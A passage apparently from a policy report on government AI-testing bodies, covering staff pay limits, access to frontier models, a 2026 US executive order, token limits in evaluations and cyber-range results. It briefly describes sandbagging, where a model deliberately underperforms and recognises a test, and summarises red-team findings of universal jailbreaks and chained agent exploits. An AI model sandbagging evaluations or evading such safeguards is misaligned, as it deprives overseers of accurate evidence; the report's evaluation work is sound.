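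By law, nobody on the General Schedule can earn more than level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political posts. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) puts level IV at $197,200. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, shows the effect. Grade 15 starts at $160,836 and rises by about $5,360 a step to $193,005 at the seventh step. The last three steps are all $197,200, though the tenth would be about $209,000 without the ceiling. In more expensive areas, pay reaches the ceiling earlier, so an experienced engineer may get no rise for several years.

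The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, also uses broader pay bands for some staff. These let managers move people through a wider pay range without changing their grade, but they don't raise the maximum salary. In the Alaska table of the department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026), the band equivalent to grade 15 also ends at $197,200.

Tech Force, the two-year programme for technologists, offers salaries near the General Schedule ceiling. Fortune (2025) reported an expected range of $150,000 to $200,000, with most posts at grades 13 and 14. That is high pay for people early in their careers, and more than the ordinary scale provides in many places. In Dallas, for example, grade 13 runs from $115,711 to $150,426 and grade 14 stops at $177,762. Agencies would need the higher rates of an expensive city, or some extra payment, to reach the upper part of the range. The top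 figure is $2,800 over the ceiling, though the programme may have rounded it.

OPM can approve special pay rates for occupations that are hard to fill, but the $197,200 ceiling usually applies to those as well. Agencies can also pay bonuses to recruit or keep someone, normally up to 25% of basic pay a year. A grade 15 specialist at the ceiling could therefore make about $246,500 in a year with the full 25% bonus. These bonuses are temporary, and a manager has to justify each one.

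To pay a higher salary, an agency needs "critical position pay", which Congress created in 1990 for posts that need extremely high expertise and are critical to an important mission. Until August 2026, the normal maximum was level II of the Executive Schedule, $228,000. A higher rate required "exceptional circumstances", and anything above level I also needed the President's written approval. *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), a final rule from OPM, removed both requirements, raised the normal maximum to level I and let OPM's director approve higher rates.

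| Route | Maximum in 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Applies to most professional posts |
| Senior Executive Service | $228,000 | Senior leadership posts; $209,600 in agencies without a certified appraisal system |
| Critical position pay, normal limit | $253,100 | OPM approval; 800 posts across government |
| Critical position pay, higher rate | No general maximum | Written approval from OPM's director; counts towards the same 800 posts |

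The Senior Executive Service figures come from the pay schedules of the White House (2025).

*Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from the director of OPM to personnel chiefs, acknowledges that agencies had used this authority "sparingly". In 2025 they had approval for 65 posts but were paying only 25 people under it. OPM blamed the old tests, which it called an "artificial barrier". The tests may well have discouraged agencies from applying, but they can't explain the 40 unused posts, because those agencies already had OPM's approval. The agencies may have lacked suitable candidates or the budget to pay them, or found that they didn't need the higher rate.

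The new rules should help a testing centre that wants one outstanding scientist. Kupor's examples of suitable posts include "advanced research leaders", and OPM encourages agencies to apply. The centre would have to describe the expertise needed, show that it has difficulty recruiting, explain why other payments wouldn't work, and supply evidence of market pay. To pay more than $253,100, it would also need to show that a particular person was exceptionally well qualified. Doing this seems reasonable for a chief scientist, but it would be much harder for fifteen very good engineers who aren't famous.

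The recruit takes some risk too, because an agency can reduce or stop critical pay after an annual review, and an employee who has been warned of this in advance can't appeal. Critical pay also replaces the local pay adjustment, and it counts towards an annual limit on total pay, so the employee may have to wait for part of any bonus.

Most of the expansion so far is for another purpose. In May 2026 President Trump approved up to 400 critical posts, paying up to $400,000 each, for people who work on national security investment programmes. These posts count towards the limit of 800 and, together with the 65 existing approvals, would leave 335 for every other specialism in the federal government.

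### EU grades and take-home pay

The AI Office's salaries depend on the type of contract. Its 2024 call for technology specialists offered contracts in function group IV, the highest group for contract staff. Under EU rules, these recruits start at grade 13, 14 or 16, depending on experience, with basic pay of very roughly €50,000 to €75,000 a year. Those who move to Brussels from another country usually also get an expatriation allowance of 16%. EU staff pay a tax to the Union instead of national income tax on their salaries. By a rough calculation, an unmarried recruit from abroad at grade 13 might take home about €4,000 a month.

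UK AISI's salaries for recent master's graduates start at about €75,000, near the top of that range of basic pay. European allowances and lower tax make up part of the difference, but the British scale has four levels above level 3. This helps explain why technical staff might leave Brussels for London.

Low pay can't fully explain the AI Office's trouble hiring. The long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser offered roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month, about what UK AISI pays at level 7.

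### Laboratory salaries and shares

Pay at a frontier lab has two main parts, and governments can compete only on salary. In 2025, Anthropic often advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers in the United States. An engineer who moved from such a job to the top of the General Schedule would lose at least $100,000 a year. Critical pay at its normal maximum would make up a little over half of that loss, and the $400,000 rate would make up all of it.

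The other part is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards can pull up an average like this, so a typical engineer may have received much less. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and they may fall in value before the employee can sell them. But even a tenth of that average would be $150,000 a year, about three-quarters of the federal ceiling.

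A government can't offer its staff shares, as the labs do. It could in theory make up the difference in salary, but ministers would have to defend paying a tester many times what the head of the department earns. Matching the labs' total pay is therefore unrealistic. A more useful aim is to pay enough that someone who wants to do the work can afford to take the job and stay in it.

Equity also makes leaving a company expensive. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, a process called vesting, and an employee who resigns loses any that have not yet vested. Tech Force's managers may keep their shares, but LawAI points out that ethics officials may have to review each case for conflicts of interest as the person's projects change. It says the problem is probably worst for senior managers, who have the most at stake. Giving up the shares would remove the conflict but make the pay cut far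 larger.

### How other regulators left the ordinary scale

American financial regulators faced a similar problem competing with banks for staff. After the savings and loan crisis, a 1989 law let several banking agencies set their own pay but required them to keep it comparable with one another's. The benchmark is still government pay, but at agencies that also have to recruit people a bank might want. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similar freedom in 2002.

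Congressional auditors found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. Departures fell after the higher pay took effect, which is some evidence for special pay scales. But by then the technology share bubble had burst, and Wall Street and its law firms were hiring fewer people. Higher pay probably helped, though the timing makes it hard to say how much.

The Food and Drug Administration got a broader exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. For its work on medical products, it can hire outstanding scientific and technical staff without the usual competitive procedure and pay them up to the President's salary of $400,000. Congress addressed hiring speed and pay together, which makes sense for AI testers as well. Some candidates at UK AISI are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent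 and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

These precedents suit a testing centre better than critical pay does. They cover whole categories of staff, so a manager can build a team without asking OPM to approve each exceptional hire. They also last, whereas critical pay is reviewed every year, which makes it hard for an employee to get a mortgage based on the higher salary. One objection is that other agencies would ask for the same treatment, since nurses, cyber defenders and nuclear inspectors are scarce too. Congress could limit the exemption to people who evaluate frontier models, but somebody would have to stop managers from labelling other new IT posts as model evaluation.

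More generous pay rules also need funding. Twenty testers at $400,000 each would cost $8 million in salaries alone, and the US centre received $10 million for all of 2026. Tech Force has a similar weakness because, according to LawAI, agencies must pay the salaries from their own budgets.

### How much pay explains

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". In the same passage, it named prestige and the chance to learn as other attractions of the labs. These may matter as much as money to young researchers, who will earn more in ten years if they spend the next two working with the best people on the newest models. A government that matched lab salaries but offered dull work would still lose many candidates.

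UK AISI has tried to make the work itself attractive. On its careers page, it promises access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. A lab can match some of these, but its staff would normally see only their own employer's unreleased models. The institute may therefore be the better place to work for someone who wants to compare companies' safeguards.

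The early results support the Taskforce's bet. According to AISI's *Third progress report*, the institute had brought in 23 researchers and leaders from DeepMind and Oxford since October 2023. It kept growing quickly after that. Lab pay was therefore not an absolute barrier to recruitment. But the institute paid far more than an ordinary civil service salary, so its growth can't show that the mission alone would have been enough.

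The appeal of the mission probably works best on people who can afford lower pay. A researcher who has already sold some OpenAI shares can accept £145,000 without much hardship. Someone equally able who has student debts and a new baby may not be able to, so relying on mission narrows the range of people who apply. As with the Horizon fellowships, this approach may also favour people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Better pay would help recruit good engineers who are merely curious about the problem.

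Keeping people is a different task from attracting them, because the novelty of working near the Prime Minister wears off while the difference in pay adds up every year. UK AISI's leaders appear to have noticed this. In its advertisement for the pay post, AISI described a labour market very different from most of the civil service's and called pay and retention "top priorities" for its director and chief technical officer. The person hired would develop and maintain the institute's evidence on pay.

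Testimonials from people who joined the institute can't show why others refused or left. The careers page quotes praise from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, its former chief scientist and former research director, but neither quotation includes a reason for leaving. The most useful figures would be the share of job offers that candidates turn down, the pay they accept elsewhere, and the reasons staff give when they resign. If most of those who refused had accepted offers only £20,000 higher, a bigger allowance would be a cheap remedy. If they had taken millions in shares, the institute would do better to spend the money on computing power.

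In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the government found it hard to recruit in general, and harder still to recruit testers, who could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and said that this would take resources.

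A tour of duty makes the pay cut easier to accept because it is temporary. An engineer who gives up $100,000 a year in salary loses $200,000 over two years and $1 million over ten, not counting shares. Many people would accept the two-year loss for interesting work and a useful line on a CV. Recent arrivals from the labs would also know the current methods.

A two-year tour, however, gives the government less than two years of work. If a recruit spends the first three months getting a clearance and learning the job, and the last three looking for another job, about 18 productive months remain. After the recruit leaves, someone else has to remember why the team designed a test in a certain way. Tours of duty could supply much of a centre's technical staff, but it would still need a permanent core, and the ordinary pay ceiling is most damaging for those people.

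Recruits also have to believe that government will value their industry experience. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the US centre in 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. A lab engineer reading that might reasonably turn down a stint in government at any salary on the federal scale.

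## Access to models, computing power and budgets

Government engineers need more than a laptop and a customer account to assess a frontier model. For a cyber test, they need the developer's permission to use the right version of the model, machines on which to build a practice network, and money for the large amount of text the model produces while it attacks. A shortage of any of these tends to make the model look safer than it is. Without access, the engineers test an older model. With too few machines, they build a network so simple that the result means little, and if the money runs out, they stop early and record that the model failed.

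### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Testers who use the public interface have the same access as any customer. If the model breaks into a practice network for them, other customers could get the same help. If it refuses, they know only that the safeguards stopped those particular requests, and someone more patient might succeed by rewording them.

A version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If testers make a serious attempt to get this version to do a dangerous task and it fails, the public version probably can't do the task either. If it succeeds, public safety depends on the safeguards, and testers also need the public version to find out how hard those safeguards are to get around.

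Government teams also need to know which version of a model they have. Developers save many versions during training, known as checkpoints, and these can differ in ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's practice networks from end to end. If the institute had tested only the older checkpoint, its results would not have shown what the newer one could do.

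Testers can draw stronger conclusions about what a model can't do if they have access to its internal details. They might read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, examine its internal activity, or train it further. A model can score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its reasoning may show that it recognised the test. If a little extra training on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability. Few developers would give testers the weights, because a thief could run the model from a stolen copy, but testers can do some of this work on the developer's computers.

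The developer's records contain information that outside testing can't provide. They can show whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a good score meaningless, and whether the company ran ten internal tests and reported only the best three. They also show how the company's staff already use the model. At Boeing, the alarming simulator result was in such records. But records cover only what the developer thought to look for, so they can't replace independent tests.

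Testers need enough time, whatever their level of access. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O’Brien, collects comments from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman, one of the staff, says outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Three weeks with a good test version of a model may be more useful than three days of full access.

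### Voluntary access, from June 2023 to May 2026

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models. They could have met that wording by giving priority access to models already on sale. The companies that came to Bletchley in November agreed to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given UK AISI their models in advance. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch in June 2024. The first year of voluntary access therefore produced some tests, but the companies decided when they happened.

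MeriTalk reports that the American centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements let NIST receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing adds that they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

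On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

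These terms are much better than the 2023 promises. A tester with an unrestricted model and a secure room can compare the model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The figure of 40 evaluations is harder to interpret. NIST didn't say how long testers had for each one or how many were done before a model's release, so an afternoon's check of an old model would count the same as a month's work on a new one.

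The government renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so a new president can alter the terms as easily as a company that changes its mind. Later that May, the Commerce Department removed its website's description of the agreements with the three new companies without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal left outsiders with less information to hold the government or the companies to their agreements, though it doesn't show that testing stopped.

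### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the intelligence and cyber agencies, instead of CAISI, the main role in the government's review of new models. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the review system. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

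Under the order, the agencies develop classified benchmarks (standard tests) of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also set the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's assistant for science and technology, CISA's director and others.

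If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as the operators of hospitals or power networks. These partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, would normally get the model before the public. The order's deadline is therefore earlier than the one often given in news reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, which describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

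The White House text also says that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can decline to take part, give less than 30 days or, presumably, release a model after an unfavourable result.

The NSA is a sensible choice for the cyber side of the work. Its staff know how skilled attackers operate and can compare a model with tools that no private evaluator has seen. Keeping the tests secret also makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well on published tests, and criminals might learn something from them.

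The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. This objection simplifies the order a little, because other agencies help develop the threshold. But the NSA takes part at both stages, and the officials its director must consult have no veto. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, every decision based on it will repeat the mistake, and hardly anyone outside will know enough to notice.

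As a remedy, the Federation proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies still make the final decision. Outside institutions run these centres, which have secure buildings and don't rely on AI developers for income. They do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Even so, having a second group of engineers who could say that a benchmark was too easy would be a real improvement.

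The experts Rosen and O'Brien quote are more concerned about what the benchmark leaves out. Bearman wants the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that do AI research. O'Brien points out that companies use their most capable models internally first and sometimes never release them, and wants the NSA to include those models. A review triggered by a planned release could miss a model that a company is already using to build its successor.

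The Congressional Research Service notes that the order also relies on existing appropriations, with no new money, and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have. The Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The last problem is partly about staff, since if testers are busy with another model for 20 of the 30 days of access, they have only 10 days for the review.

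The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to large companies. The day after Stan's article, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished.

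The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report based on three unnamed sources, says that open-source models are exempt from review. If this is correct, the exemption covers the models for which a review before release would be most useful, because anyone can download their weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take back the copies.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but thinks the government could do it more openly. She points out that for decades the government has published which encryption key lengths and hardware speeds require a company to seek permission to export, while keeping its methods for assessing products classified. For AI, it could publish the abilities that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret. A small developer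 would then know whether the review process applied to it.

De Mooy also doubts that access is fully voluntary. While officials were writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. Companies that saw this might volunteer access for fear of similar restrictions. In the title of an article in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If so, developers face some of the pressure of licensing but have no published criteria they could use to challenge a decision.

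Conner reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI would lose the most from such a rule, because most of the models it needs access to come from American companies.

The latest American arrangement gives private auditors more access than it gives government testers. On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such an auditor could see a developer's internal records, which matter most for judging whether the developer's own tests were honest. CNA lists no milestone for showing those records to government testers.

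### What European law adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act. If these don't show whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk of serious, large-scale harm, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model without the provider's consent. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

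On paper, these powers cover everything from the public interface to the developer's records, and they put European officials in a stronger position than their British or American colleagues to press developers on difficult questions.

But the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission may get access to a model only after its release. British and American testers who have a good working relationship with the developer can see it weeks earlier, when the developer can still change it easily. The Commission may find it harder to get access to a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

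The AI Office also started with its mildest power, formally requesting information from providers, and at that stage it had not used its power to demand access to a model. This is a normal way to begin an investigation, and requests for documents suit an office with more lawyers than machine-learning engineers. A unit of about 40 people couldn't evaluate every new frontier model anyway. If it thoroughly evaluated one or two a year, the other developers would have a good reason to keep their records in order.

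### How cheap tests understate cyber ability

A tester with access to the right model can still underestimate its abilities by stopping a test too soon. An AI agent reads, reasons, issues commands and checks the results using tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Because tokens cost money, testers usually limit how many an agent can use in each attempt. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that such limits can make frontier models look much less able than they are.

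The research behind this finding covers twelve models and seven sets of tasks. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model tried each problem five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. The researchers let the models keep submitting answers, had them summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and raised token limits to between ten and a thousand times the defaults.

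They also used results that UK AISI had already collected on cyberattacks. Ten models had attempted 71 tasks that required breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models had attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens.

Extra tokens helped a lot in some fields and hardly at all in others:

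| Set of tasks | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
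| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in mathematics varied widely between models and came from only twelve problems. The gains in software were small partly because the existing token limits were already high. When AISI started from one million tokens, it found a gain of about 25% on the two software sets, so testing below the published limits could still substantially underestimate a model's performance.

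In the hidden-text tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even these expensive tests didn't show the full extent of what the models could do. The models solved around 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

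AISI also converted the results into human working time by estimating the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who saw only the two-hour figure would underestimate what the models could do for anyone willing to pay for more tokens.

The token limit also affects estimates of how fast the danger is growing. AISI had found that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, but it had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month rate also held over that year, the steeper trend would mean doubling roughly every three months.

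Long tasks have more steps, so they take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. Extra tokens probably help most when the model can check its own progress, as it can when breaking into a computer system, by testing whether a password works. A model giving medical advice gets no such signal, which may be why extra tokens helped it so little.

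The testers told the models when they had succeeded at a cyber task, and in the main experiment they counted an attempt as a success if any of its many answers was right. Both choices could make the models look better than they would in a real attack, but neither matters much for a break-in, because a real attacker also knows when a password works and needs it to work only once. In an earlier UK AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved results on two practice networks, by up to 59%.

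High token limits don't suit every purpose. McFadyen and colleagues point out that expensive tests show what a well-funded group could achieve, while cheap tests are more informative about people with little money. A government needs both, and it should publish the token limit next to each score. It should also expect today's expensive results to become cheap as token prices fall.

The extra cost is significant for a small team. Running all 71 tasks five times at 50 million tokens each would use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that is about $89,000, compared with $4,400 at the lower token limit. The real cost would be lower because an attempt ends when the model succeeds, but testing ten models for this one kind of risk could still cost several hundred thousand dollars. A developer could supply the tokens free, but the testers would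 then depend on it for how long the tests can run as well as for access to the model.

### What public supercomputers can and can't do

In a late 2023 press release, the UK government promised its AI testers, then called the Taskforce, priority access to the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. It later promised the AI Security Institute guaranteed, dedicated access to public computing in a policy paper. The two supercomputers make up a £300 million first phase of public investment, and Isambard-AI has 5,444 of the specialised chips that run AI models, according to the UK government (2025). Isambard-AI ranked 11th among the world's supercomputers in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

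These machines can't replace access to companies' models, since a tester in Bristol who wants to run OpenAI's latest model still has to send queries to OpenAI's computers. Isambard-AI is useful for other work, such as studying models whose weights are public, training small models to test a new safeguard, or running software that reads thousands of pages of test logs. A team that practises on open models will also work faster when a company gives it a closed one for two weeks.

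Governments also struggle to buy supercomputers in time. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, concludes in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that the country's supercomputers have lagged behind those available elsewhere. A 2023 review recommended building a machine about 50 times as powerful as the national research computer, ARCHER2, by 2026. The government cancelled the plan in 2024 because of short-term costs. It now expects to spend up to £750 million to build a replacement and run it for five years, but the auditors expected ARCHER2 to close 13 months before the new machine starts.

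That gap affects climate scientists and chemists more than AI testers, who have Isambard-AI. But ARCHER2 fell from 22nd to 88th in the world in about four years, and AI hardware is ageing at least as fast. The government has committed another £1 billion to expand its AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Testers will probably need part of that just to keep up with larger open models.

### Comparing the budgets

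Congress gave the US centre $10 million for 2026. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. Transformer calculates that adding half the loan brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Bills in Congress could raise the regular funding, but the loan will not provide money beyond those two years.

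Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American total, while other reports put it at about eight times. The two ratios are consistent because they use different American figures, $15 million and $10 million. Almost six times $15 million is a little less than $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million. A British budget of $85 million, for example, would be 5.7 times the larger American figure and 8.5 times the smaller one. At $1.33 to the pound, $80 million to $90 million is about £60 million to £68 million a year.

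Official British figures make this estimate plausible but don't prove it. The £100 million that ministers announced for the Taskforce in 2023 was an initial sum, not an annual budget, and would last about a year and a half at this rate. A hundred technical staff at the middle of the institute's pay scale would cost about £13 million a year with pensions, and another 150 colleagues might cost £10 million or so, at about £70,000 each. That leaves more than half of the estimated budget for tokens, outside contractors, research grants and offices, which seems reasonable for an organisation that has to run very long tests.

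Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If its budget is almost six times as large, it can spend up to about twice as much per employee. This may help it pay its technical allowances, and it makes a British tester less likely to have to choose between testing a second model and testing the first for longer.

The comparison leaves out what other agencies spend. The NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have staff and secure computers that don't appear in the US centre's budget, just as GCHQ's don't appear in UK AISI's. America's total capacity to test for cyber and weapons risks is therefore much larger than $15 million would fund. But a cyber agency also has to fund a lot of other work, and its work on AI is classified under the June order.

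## What government testing teams have found

Government testers have found serious flaws in the protections around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the developers didn't already know about. This is evidence against Schmidt's claim on NBC that nobody outside the AI industry could understand what a frontier model makes possible. The testers' results on what models can do are weaker evidence against his claim, because most of them confirm and measure abilities that the developers had already announced.

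### Flaws that OpenAI had missed

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user. The US centre, then called CAISI, had early access to the system to learn how it worked, and later tested the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites.

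The testers at first thought the flaws were harmless, because OpenAI's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The work required skills in both conventional security and machine learning, and a team with only one of these would probably have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

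From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

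UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. UK AISI judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

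The number of reports overstates the danger to the public, because real attackers would have had none of this help and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI also wrote its description of the work to show that the partnership succeeded, and it had no reason to list reports it decided not to act on. But NIST describes the US centre's part similarly and adds that Anthropic also made concrete security improvements because of the centre's findings.

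Most other public evidence of this kind is in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. That is what one would expect given the difference in staff and money. But developers decide whom to credit, and the US centre's classified results wouldn't appear in the cards. The ChatGPT Agent case shows that the American team could find such flaws when it had the access and the time.

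### Testing whether a model can take over a network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI tested whether it could carry out a complete attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that each test a single skill. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025. A real break-in requires dozens of such steps in sequence, so AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, its 32-step practice network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

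Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about how it would handle industrial equipment.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

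The rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version is more capable.

Neither network had active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

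The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the security design. The builders did not deliberately include a route through the network, and its machines ran automated security software. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

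Two models solved Zero Energy, as AISI announced on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, excluding one that an unrelated fault cut short.

| Practice network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
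| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many criminals could afford such runs if they could get a model with its safeguards off.

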